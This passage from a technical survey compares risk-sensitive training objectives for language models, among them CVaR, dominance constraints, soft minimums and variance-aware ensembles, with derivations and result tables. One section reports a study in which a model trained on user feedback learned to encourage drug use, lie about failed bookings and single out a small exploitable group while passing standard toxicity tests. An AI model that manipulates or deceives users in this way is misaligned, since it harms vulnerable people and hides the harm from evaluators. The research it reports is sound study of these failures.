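Skalse and Abate present a second theorem, which covers several rewards at once, as a relative of Harsanyi's. If a single reward ranks policies the same way as some rule for combining objectives, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Max-min, which ranks policies by their lowest-scoring objective, therefore cannot be expressed as a single reward unless the same objective is lowest under every policy.

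The conditions matter for language models. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, since training rarely finds the best one. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They also count every conceivable sequence of states, including those that are impossible in a given environment. They note that the result on risk can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state.

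In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so each state contains its own history and the possible states form a tree. The reward model usually scores the response once, at the end. To optimise entropic risk over responses, a developer can replace that score $r$ with $1-e^{-\beta r}$ and train as before, so the theorem does not rule it out. CVaR, the standard deviation and max-min across groups of users cannot be expressed this way, because the average of any per-response score is linear in the policy's probabilities and these three objectives are not. Training on them requires an algorithm that estimates something about the whole distribution of scores during training.

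## The case for guarding against the worst outcomes

Suppose one policy always gives responses worth 5 points, while another gives responses worth 5.1 points 99% of the time and −4.9 points otherwise. Both average 5, so the average objective ranks them equally. People who want to guard against the worst responses think the first policy is clearly better. If a bad response persuades someone to stop taking their medication, slightly better answers for 99 other users don't help that person.

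CVaR makes part of this view precise. Raising a score that is already above the quantile leaves CVaR unchanged, so no improvement to good responses can make up for a worse tail. Within the tail, however, CVaR is an ordinary average, so no outcome counts for more than $1/\alpha$ times its weight in the mean. If one response in ten thousand is already in the tail and gets ten points worse, the mean falls by 0.001 and CVaR at $\alpha = 10\%$ falls by 0.01. Someone who thinks that nothing could make up for a death would need a far smaller $\alpha$, or a separate limit on how often responses lead to one.

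Reward models trained on comparisons seldom score a very bad response low enough for the average to reflect how bad it is. A tail objective doesn't need such precise scores, because which responses fall into the tail depends only on their order. A developer who can recognise the worst responses can therefore concentrate training on them without knowing exactly how bad they are. This works only if scores are comparable across prompts or the developer ranks the responses to each prompt separately.

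### Harm to two users in a hundred

Ordinary training can create a harmful tail where none existed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or a discussion of politics. A second language model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a ten-point scale, according to the researchers' blog post, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*. The training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

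The simulated users were easy to exploit. Those tempted by drugs gave high ratings when the model encouraged them to use drugs, and those who couldn't see that a booking had failed gave high ratings when the model told them it had succeeded. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and theft and lying about bookings.

In the emotional-support setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable, while the rest gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved well with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

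Suppose a judge outside the conversation gives the replies to every user a 7 before training. After training, it gives the replies to 98% of users a 7.3 and the replies to the other 2% a −7. The mean rises from 7 to 7.01, while CVaR over the worst-served 2% of users falls from 7 to −7.

This contrast depends on using the judge's scores. The exploitable users liked the manipulative replies, so the lowest user ratings would not include those replies. CVaR training on user ratings might even make the manipulation worse. At the start of training, exploitable users want encouragement but get sound advice, so they probably give some of the lowest ratings, and CVaR would put extra weight on pleasing them.

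The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can concentrate harm on a small group without changing the usual measures. But it supports a tail objective only if the score measures harm independently of what users like. A language-model judge could usually identify harmful replies in the emotional-support and political settings, but it often failed in the other two. When the researchers used such a judge to remove harmful conversations from the booking data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the emotional-support setting, although it improved the test scores.

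All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that they are not representative of people in general. They argue that a small minority of real users who behave this way would be enough for the harmful behaviour to emerge. The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model.

### Training on the tail

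To train on CVaR, an algorithm has to find the tail of the current policy's responses again in every round. It samples a batch of $B$ prompts, generates a response to each and scores the responses with the reward model. Then it sorts the scores, finds the quantile $\hat q$ and updates the policy using only the responses at or below it. In its basic form, the direction of the update is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

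where $\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the change to the policy's parameters that makes response $y_i$ more likely. Suppose ten responses score 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 2 and −4, and $\alpha$ is 30%. The quantile is 5. The update makes the response that scored −4 less likely, with a weight of 9, and the one that scored 2 less likely, with a weight of 3. It ignores the other eight.

No weight in this formula is positive, so the policy learns only what to avoid. Chaudhary and colleagues start from a model already trained to imitate positive text and introduce risk aversion gradually, so that the policy also learns from good responses. They also use proximal policy optimisation, which compares each score with a learned prediction, so a response in the tail can become more likely if it did better than expected.

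Their schedule has three phases. The policy first trains on the whole batch. The schedule then drops the highest-scoring responses at a steady rate until only the worst fraction $\alpha$ remains, and the policy trains on that fraction for the remaining rounds. On their film-review task they used 194 rounds, batches of 128 responses and $\alpha=40\%$. The policy trained on all 128 responses for the first 30 rounds, on the worst 94 in round 100 and on the worst 52 from round 185, so it trained at its nominal risk level for only about the last ten rounds.

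The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Separate classifiers scored the continuations. Each classifier applies one scale to any text, so its scores are comparable across prompts. The baselines included ordinary RLHF and Quark, an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour. The table gives average scores for continuations of the most negative or toxic prompts.

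| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training performed best on all three tasks. Its gains on the two toxicity tasks are much larger than the variation between three training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain because the runs varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.51 for the risk-averse method and 0.37 for ordinary RLHF.

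The tail in this table consists of prompts. Each batch mixed responses to many prompts, so training also concentrated mostly on prompts that were hard to continue well. A model could score well on this measure and still give a terrible response to an ordinary prompt one time in a hundred.

Risk-averse training also raised the average over all prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text and from 1.01 to 1.24 when GPT-J, a larger model with six billion parameters, continued the film reviews. This is puzzling because ordinary RLHF is supposed to maximise the average. It had evidently stopped short of the maximum, so some of the improvement in the tail may come from stronger optimisation in general. The results for different values of $\alpha$ also suggest this. Lowering $\alpha$ from 40% to 20% on film reviews raised the average from 1.57 to 1.76 and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model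 predicts ordinary text, from 46.3 to 48.6. Both increases would be expected if a lower $\alpha$ simply pushed the policy further from its starting point.

### One model with adjustable caution

Sorting a batch is a crude way to find the tail, and the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to do without it. CVaR is the solution to a small maximisation problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\Big\}$$

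Here $\eta$ is a guess at the quantile, and the second term penalises every score below that guess. For policy B, which has eight 9s and two 1s, at $\alpha=30\%$, a guess of 1 gives 1, a guess of 5 gives 2.33, and a guess of 9 gives 3.67, which is the maximum and the correct CVaR. The formula also handles ties correctly, unlike the shortcut of averaging every score at or below the quantile.

A developer can train $\eta$ alongside the policy. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this to train one policy, $\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)$, that takes the risk level $\alpha$ as an input. Different uses call for different levels of caution, and the earlier method needs a separate model for each level. With the new method, whoever deploys the model can choose $\alpha$ after training.

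In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts and a risk level $\alpha$ for each, then samples several responses to every prompt. A small network predicts the threshold $\eta(x,\alpha)$. At $\alpha=10\%$, each response that scores above the threshold pushes it up by one unit, and each response below pushes it down by nine, so the threshold stops moving on average when one response in ten falls below it. Because the threshold depends on the prompt, the tail now consists of the worst responses to the same prompt. This avoids the problem of arbitrary zero points, since adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts its threshold by the same amount.

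The policy stores five sets of adjustments to some of its parameters, and another small network blends them according to $\alpha$. These additions increased the number of parameters by 1% and the training time by 8%. Putting the risk level into the prompt as text worked less well. Liu and colleagues trained the policy at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it at the levels in between. The table shows CVaR on a safety task and the film-review task for Pythia-70M, a tiny research model.

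| Model | Safety, α = 20% | Safety, α = 80% | Reviews, α = 20% | Reviews, α = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Trained only at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Sharing one model barely worsens these scores. But a larger language model rated the separate models' safety responses better 56.4% of the time at $\alpha=20\%$ and 52.5% at 80%. Sharing therefore worsens responses somewhat more than the training scores indicate, especially where caution matters most.

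On the safety task, the model trained only at 10% (third row) came within 0.1 points of the separate models at both levels, so one cautious model would have been nearly enough. The adjustable model looks more useful for film reviews, where the cautious model fell from 0.91 to 0.79 at $\alpha=80\%$. But the standard deviation between runs on that task was about 0.25, twice the size of that drop.

Liu and colleagues know of no generally accepted procedure, in AI or elsewhere, for choosing $\alpha$. They suggest that researchers later estimate it from people's choices. They also warn that a user could reduce the caution, and recommend that developers allow only a tested range of values in medicine, law and emergencies.

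### Comparing whole distributions

Stochastic dominance, which requires improvement at every quantile, removes the need to choose $\alpha$. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, turn this requirement into a training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to give each preferred response a higher score than the rejected response to the same prompt. Their method trains the model to make the whole distribution of preferred scores dominate the distribution of rejected scores. The preferred and rejected responses can come from different prompts, so the method can use data in which people rated single responses.

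The score of a response is $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, which measures how much more likely training has made it. The algorithm sorts the preferred scores and the rejected scores separately, matches them by rank and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(u_{(i)}-v_{(i)}\big)$$

where $u_{(i)}$ and $v_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest preferred and rejected scores, and $h$ is a penalty that is larger for negative gaps. If the preferred responses score 1, 4 and 6 and the rejected ones 2, 3 and 5, the gaps are −1, 1 and 1. The penalty is then largest at the bottom, where dominance fails.

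Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty, explains the sorting. When the scores lie on a line and the penalty for a move is convex, matching by rank is always an optimal plan. A computer can therefore use an ordinary sort to solve a problem that usually takes a lot of computation.

The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter model Merlinite-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. Their method's version for unpaired data won 31.3% of comparisons, and its version for paired data won 29.9%. DPO won 27.4%, KTO won 24.9%, and the model before training won 17.1%. Results on knowledge and mathematics tests were similar across the methods.

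A win rate is an average, so these results show that dominance training can produce a good model but not that it reduces rare failures. Two details also weaken the link to the tail. First, the method compares how much training has raised the probability of responses in a dataset, not how harmful the model's own responses are. Second, the best-performing penalty was $h(z)=\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ with $\beta=0.01$, which is almost a straight line for small gaps. A gap of −10 influences the policy with a relative strength of 0.52, and a gap of +10 with 0.48. The difference becomes large only when gaps approach 100, where the strengths are 0.73 and 0.27. When gaps are small, the method therefore nearly maximises the difference between the two means.

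The version for unpaired data also reintroduces the zero-point problem, because the prompt-dependent term that cancels in DPO doesn't cancel when the algorithm sorts responses to different prompts together. The paired version avoids this by taking the difference between the two responses to each prompt and requiring the new policy's differences to dominate the reference policy's.

### A constraint that counts only improvements

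Chittepu and colleagues apply dominance directly to harm. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost of harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. If we reverse the sign of the costs, so that higher scores mean less harm, the condition is

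$$G=\int_0^1\big(Q_{\pi}(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

where $Q_\pi$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ are the quantiles of the trained policy and the reference policy, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

Training on this condition requires calculating how $G$ changes when any one quantile moves. In the exact transport problem, a small shift in one quantile can abruptly change which quantiles the optimal plan matches, so RAD solves a smoothed version instead. It builds a table with a row for each quantile of the trained policy and a column for each quantile of the reference policy. An entry is large where the transport problem puts a small penalty on moving probability from one to the other. The algorithm rescales the rows so that each has the right total, then does the same for the columns, and repeats until both sets of totals are right. These Sinkhorn iterations use only multiplication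 and division, so standard software can calculate how the result depends on each quantile.

A weight $\phi(q)$ inside the integral can emphasise the worst quantiles. If $L$ is the matching sum over quantiles that got worse, then

$$\rho_\phi(\pi)-\rho_\phi(\text{ref})=G_\phi-L_\phi$$

where $\rho_\phi$ is the spectral risk measure with weights $\phi$. With equal weights, this is the difference between the two means. With all the weight on the worst tenth, it is the difference in CVaR at 10%.

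The condition $G\ge\kappa$ does not enforce dominance, which requires $L=0$. Suppose the reference policy has ten responses that all score 0, and a new policy has nine that score 12 and one that scores −100. Then $G=0.9\times 12=10.8$, which satisfies the condition at $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments. But $L=0.1\times 100=10$. The worst tenth of responses has fallen from 0 to −100, while the mean has risen by only 0.8.

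Safe RLHF would reject this policy, because its limit in the experiments required the mean to improve by about 10. The unweighted condition is never stricter than a matching limit on the average. The improvement in the mean is $G-L$, so any policy that improves the mean by $\kappa$ has $G$ of at least $\kappa$. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth leaves the same problem within that tenth. If it contains ten responses, nine can improve by 12 while the other falls by 100.

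Chittepu and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They guarantee that spectral risk improves by at least $\kappa-L_\phi$, which equals the full $\kappa$ only if $L_\phi$ is zero. They write that $L_\phi$ typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they don't report it separately in their results or supplementary material. A real dominance constraint would put an upper limit on $L$ instead of a lower limit on $G$.

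The update rule works better than the condition suggests. Apart from the smoothing, it gives each response a bonus for every improved quantile at or below its own score. In the example, a response that scores 12 gets the full bonus and one that scores −100 gets none, so training still favours safer responses. But a response that scores −5 also gets none, so the bonus doesn't distinguish a minor lapse from a disaster when both score below the lowest improved quantile.

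The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, and used the cost model to judge its responses. The version with CVaR weights gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference policy. Its worst tenth was better than Safe RLHF's and its average was slightly worse, as expected when optimising for the tail. Equal weights gave 92%, and weights concentrated around a single quantile gave 88%, with large differences between runs.

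GPT-4o-mini then judged responses to HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts from outside the training data. The CVaR version of RAD won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. With weights that rise exponentially towards the worst quantiles, RAD won 28.0% and lost 19.9%. With equal weights, it lost slightly more often than it won. So the advantage over Safe RLHF seems to come from the extra weight on the tail, and dominance itself may contribute little.

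Even true dominance would leave some people unprotected, because RAD pools the responses to all prompts. If medical and legal questions are equally common, and medical answers fall from 10 to −10 while legal answers rise from −10 to 10, the distribution of scores stays the same.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

The mathematics of the tail works equally well in the other direction. Since 2025, researchers who train models on mathematics and programming have proposed maximising pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. For numerical scores, the expected best and worst of $k$ independent responses are

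$$\int_0^1 Q(q)\,k\,q^{k-1}\,dq\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1 Q(q)\,k\,(1-q)^{k-1}\,dq$$

The second formula is a spectral risk measure. One of RAD's weightings is this formula with $k=3$, so it aims to improve the worst of three responses. The first formula is risk-seeking because it puts its weight on the highest scores. Other risk-seeking objectives make $\beta$ negative in the entropic formula or average the best fraction of scores instead of the worst.

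In a simple version of the training step, the algorithm samples $k$ responses to a prompt and gives all of them the highest score in the group. Giving them the lowest score instead would train the policy to improve its worst response.

Pass@k shifts effort towards hard problems. With $k=8$, a small increase in the success rate $p$ counts 5.6 times as much as it would under the mean when $p$ is 5%, but only a sixteenth as much when $p$ is 50%. If the goal is for all eight attempts to succeed, the increase counts 5.6 times as much when $p$ is 95%. Guarding against the worst of several pass-or-fail attempts therefore favours improving on problems the model already solves most of the time, and gives almost no reason to work on those it usually fails.

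Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each 40% of the time. The first policy has the higher average, 50% against 40%. Its pass@8 is also 50%, but the second policy's is 98%. Preferring the second makes sense if a computer can check every attempt and discard the failures, since a failure then wastes only computing time. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice usually sees one response and has no automatic way to check it.

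Without an exact checker, training has to select the best attempt by its reward model score, and the attempt with the highest score is often the one most overrated. Suppose eight responses are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.4 points too high and the lowest about 1.4 points too low. Upper-tail training would then reinforce overrated responses, and lower-tail training would focus on underrated ones.

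## The case for penalising disagreement and spread

When two responses have similar average scores, supporters of this position prefer the one whose scores are closer together. For example, they prefer a response that every judge scores 7 to one that half the judges score 9 and half score 5. This approach compares several judgements of the same response, whereas tail training compares many responses with one another.

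The reason for wanting agreement depends on whether the judgements come from separate objectives, different raters or different reward models. If a response scores high for helpfulness but low for safety, the low score points to a flaw in the response. Two raters may disagree only because they want different things. Disagreement between reward models is the strongest reason for caution, because it always means that at least one of them is wrong.

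### Uneven scores across objectives

Montero and colleagues designed their method, RVPO, to discourage responses that do well on most criteria and badly on one. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and a language model judges whether each response meets between 5 and 17 criteria written for that prompt. The algorithm then standardises each criterion's scores across the 16 responses, giving them a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An earlier method, GDPO, averages a response's standardised scores $Z_1,\dots,Z_M$. RVPO takes a soft minimum instead:

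$$A=-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\Big)$$

This is the entropic risk formula, with objectives in place of outcomes and $k$ in place of $\beta$. To see how it penalises spread, write each score as $Z_j=\mu+\delta_j$, where $\mu$ is the response's mean across objectives and the deviations $\delta_j$ average zero. The mean comes out of the logarithm:

$$A=\mu-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j e^{-k\delta_j}\Big)$$

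When $k\delta_j$ is small, $e^{-k\delta_j}$ is close to $1-k\delta_j+k^2\delta_j^2/2$. The middle terms cancel in the average, which leaves $1+k^2\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance across objectives. Since $\log(1+u)\approx u$ for small $u$,

$$A\approx\mu-\frac{k}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

The approximation is more accurate early in training than late, because $k$ rises from 0.5 to 2 in the medical experiments. For a response with scores of 1, 1 and −2, the soft minimum at $k=0.5$ is −0.54 and the approximation gives −0.50. At $k=2$ the soft minimum is −1.45, but the approximation gives −2.

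Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on medical prompts. They tested each model every 50 steps on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking criteria, and recorded its best score and its score at the end of training. The table gives means over five training runs.

| Method | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of standardised criteria (GDPO) | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
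| Weighted sum of raw criteria | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Strict minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At 14 billion parameters, RVPO's best score was 0.254, against 0.207 for GDPO. Its lead over the strongest alternatives was much smaller. Asking the judge for one overall score gave 0.242, which can't be reliably distinguished from 0.254 with only five runs and standard deviations between runs of 0.011 and 0.017. At three billion parameters, RVPO and GDPO scored almost the same, at 0.180 and 0.178.

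The methods differ more clearly at the end of training, when GDPO's scores had collapsed and RVPO had kept most of its gains. The researchers chose the schedule for $k$ by comparing HealthBench results at 7B and reused it unchanged at 14B, so the 14B result is more persuasive. The schedule matters a great deal. In single runs at 7B, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, while starting from 1 gave zero.

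Some objectives did lag under GDPO. Its best checkpoints at 7B scored 43.1% for communication and 12.3% for completeness. In a single pair of runs, RVPO improved completeness and accuracy but somewhat reduced communication. But it isn't clear that RVPO works by giving weak objectives more weight. In undisturbed runs at 3B, the consistently weakest criterion received only 1.009 times an equal share of the weight, and a strict minimum gave it less than an equal share (0.922 times).

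Standardisation probably explains this. If 15 of 16 responses meet a criterion, the one that fails gets a standardised score of about −3.9. If only one response meets it, each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. The soft minimum therefore mainly penalises lapses on criteria the policy usually meets, and it puts little pressure on criteria the policy almost always fails.

The researchers also trained models on science prompts and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice questions. With the 14B model, RVPO's best score was 38.4% and GDPO's was 39.4%, a difference of two questions. With the 7B model, RVPO led 33.8% to 32.3%. Each method was run only once, so the results show only that RVPO did not clearly lower accuracy. In another test, which involved calling software tools, RVPO learned the required format sooner than GDPO and ended with about the same accuracy.

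### Disagreement between raters

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the entropic formula to raters without changing how the policy is trained. The policy generates a pool of responses to a prompt, and DARC picks the one with the highest entropic value.

One justification is that the people who rate responses may not be representative of the people who will use the model. Suppose $n$ raters give scores $R_1,\dots,R_n$, and an adversary may replace their equal weights with any weights $q_i$ that add up to one. The adversary wants a low average but pays a price for moving far from equal weights:

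$$\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_iR_i+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i q_i\log(n\,q_i)\Big\}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one rater to another must change nothing, so $R_i+\frac{1}{\beta}\log(n\,q_i)$ has to be the same for every rater. That gives

$$q_i=\frac{e^{-\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta R_j}},\qquad \log(n\,q_i)=-\beta R_i-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{-\beta R_j}\Big)$$

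When we substitute this into the objective, the scores cancel and leave $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{-\beta R_j}\big)$, the entropic value. The response with the highest entropic value is therefore the one that would score best if an adversary made the real users differ from the raters in the most damaging way, where the adversary is penalised more for larger differences.

One of the paper's examples is a question about whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. The response with the highest average reward argued forcefully that it is, and five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. At $\beta=0.5$, the adversary puts 69% of the weight on the rater who gave it 1. This lowers the average from 5 to 2.2, and adding the penalty for moving the weights gives an entropic value of 3.5. DARC selected a calmer account of the agency's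 legal position, which raters gave 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. Its mean is 7.2 and its entropic value is 7.1.

In this example, the raters' average also favours the calmer response. The reward model picked the wrong one, and correcting that mistake didn't require penalising disagreement. Correcting similar mistakes may account for much of the improvement in the human evaluation, in which five people rated each response from 0 to 10. In the table, CVaR is the average for the worst tenth of prompts, after averaging over raters.

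| How the response was chosen | Mean rating | Standard deviation between raters | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC, highest entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC with tie-breaking | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Noise-robust training, highest average reward | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
| Noise-robust training, DARC with tie-breaking | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

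The tie-breaking version takes all responses whose entropic value is within 0.25 of the best and picks the one with the smallest standard deviation. It raised the mean human rating by half a point, although giving up some average reward for agreement would normally be expected to lower it. The reward model's average score did fall slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46 on one benchmark. Since people preferred responses with lower scores, the reward model had probably overrated the ones it scored highest.

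The last two rows use a better starting policy, whose training allowed for mislabelled comparisons. With that policy, the tie-breaking rule left the mean almost unchanged and raised CVaR by 0.4, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

Zou and colleagues also sorted the prompts into fifths by how much raters disagreed about the original response. From the least to the most disputed fifth, the average gains were 0.13, 0.24, 0.45, 0.76 and 1.04. In the least disputed fifth, 80 of 100 comparisons were ties. One would hope to see larger gains on more disputed prompts, but the size of the effect is uncertain because another analysis of human ratings in the paper gives the tie-breaking version an average gain of only 0.13 over all prompts, a quarter of the 0.52 in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.

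A deployed chatbot has no panel of raters for each new question, so DARC has a language model reword each response several times without changing the meaning. It scores every version with the reward model and uses the spread of those scores in place of disagreement among raters. This adds about 2% to the time needed to answer. The paper also reports the table's 8.08 as the result for this version of DARC, so the method seems to have chosen those responses without consulting raters.

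The substitute tracks human disagreement fairly well. The rank correlation is 0.65, or 0.41 after allowing for average reward and length. It identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance. But it measures how sensitive a reward model is to wording, and the mismatches can be large. For a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.2, while the human ratings didn't vary. Human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 for a probability problem whose answer broke off before the final number, but the reward model's scores were all the same. Zou and colleagues recommend the measure for finding prompts that people should check, not for estimating how much people disagree.

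### Disagreement between reward models

The usual remedy for errors in a single reward model is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores a developer can compare. Two papers from 2023 have their conclusions in their titles: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues.

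Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The models still gave widely different scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. To take account of this, the researchers changed the price of moving away from the reference policy. Ordinary training charges the same price for every response. Variance-aware training maximises

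$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\hat R(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

where $\hat R$ is the average score and $\sigma^2$ is its estimated variance. A response with an uncertain high score therefore gains less probability than one with an equally high score on which the models agree.

An example with three responses illustrates the benefit. The worst response also has the least reliable score. In 1,000 simulations, ordinary optimisation did worse than random choice 39% of the time, because the worst response sometimes got a very high score by luck. Taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%.

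They then trained 80 policies with each method, starting from GPT-2 and using the ten-model ensemble, and scored the results with a larger reward model that played no part in training. The average rewards were similar, 0.31 for ordinary training and 0.34 for variance-aware training. But 29% of the ordinary policies scored below the model they started from, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. A developer who trains only one policy would thus be much less likely to make the model worse with variance-aware training.

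Six further experiments with larger or newer models support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In these, a language model gave each response a range of plausible scores. Training used random draws from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true score, so the errors were random by design. In one experiment, 48% of ordinary policies and 41% of variance-aware ones did worse than the starting model, so neither kind of training had achieved much.

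Real reward models share mistakes. If all ten overrate long answers, they agree, so a variance penalty won't help. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their method is no more likely than ordinary optimisation to do worse than the starting policy, but the proof assumes independent errors with known variances. Models that differ more might share fewer mistakes. Zou and colleagues combined three reward models from different developers with a soft minimum. Their tie-breaking version beat the response with the highest average reward on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. But the same three models chose and judged the responses, so this test couldn't expose a shared mistake.

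*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, by Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), applies the same caution without assuming that each response has a score. It builds on Nash learning from human feedback, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another and looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. These estimates can rest on little evidence, so in the robust version an adversary picks the rival and also shifts the preference probabilities, within a KL-divergence budget $\rho$. The policy therefore can't rely on narrow majorities, because moving a probability from 52% to 48% requires a divergence of only 0.003, compared with 0.22 for moving one from 80% to 50%.

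Ahmed and colleagues first tried this on 60 small artificial games in which one of the three preferences was nearly even. When they tested each policy with the budget it had trained for, its worst-case result was better than the ordinary method's on all 60. But policies trained with a budget of 0.4 were too cautious when preferences could shift by only 0.05, and did worse than the ordinary method on every game. In a more realistic test, a small language model learned to write summaries, and three outside language models judged them. The robust summaries won five of six comparisons, with win rates from 58% to 73%, and were practically even in the sixth, at 49%.

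### Rejecting a response that is never worse

The main objection to penalising spread is that it can rank a response above one that is never worse and sometimes better. Suppose response A always scores 5, while response B scores 5 or 9 equally often. B has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. If the ranking uses the mean minus 1.5 standard deviations, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so A ranks first.

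To see what goes wrong, we can write the mean minus $\lambda$ standard deviations as a weighted sum of the scores, in which a score $R_i$ with probability $p_i$ has the weight

$$p_i\Big(1-\lambda\,\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For B, the 5 has a weight of 1.25 and the 9 has a weight of −0.25, so raising the 9 lowers the total. B's total of 4 is also below any average a group of raters could produce, since no mixture of 5s and 9s averages less than 5. Zou and colleagues prove that the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation is the true worst case over nearby groups of raters as long as no weight is negative. When a weight is negative, the formula gives only a lower bound on the worst case, which they accept as extra caution. But the extra caution applies to B and not to A, so it reverses their order.

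An egalitarian might still rank A first if the scores belong to different people, because A treats everyone alike. But choosing A means that half of them lose four points and nobody gains.

Supporters of penalising spread can answer by making the penalty smaller. For B, any multiplier up to 1 is safe. For $n$ equally weighted scores, the largest multiplier that is safe in every case is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five raters but only 0.1 for 101. Many published penalties are larger. The summary measure that Zou and colleagues report alongside their main results subtracts about two standard deviations, which would give B a value of 3.

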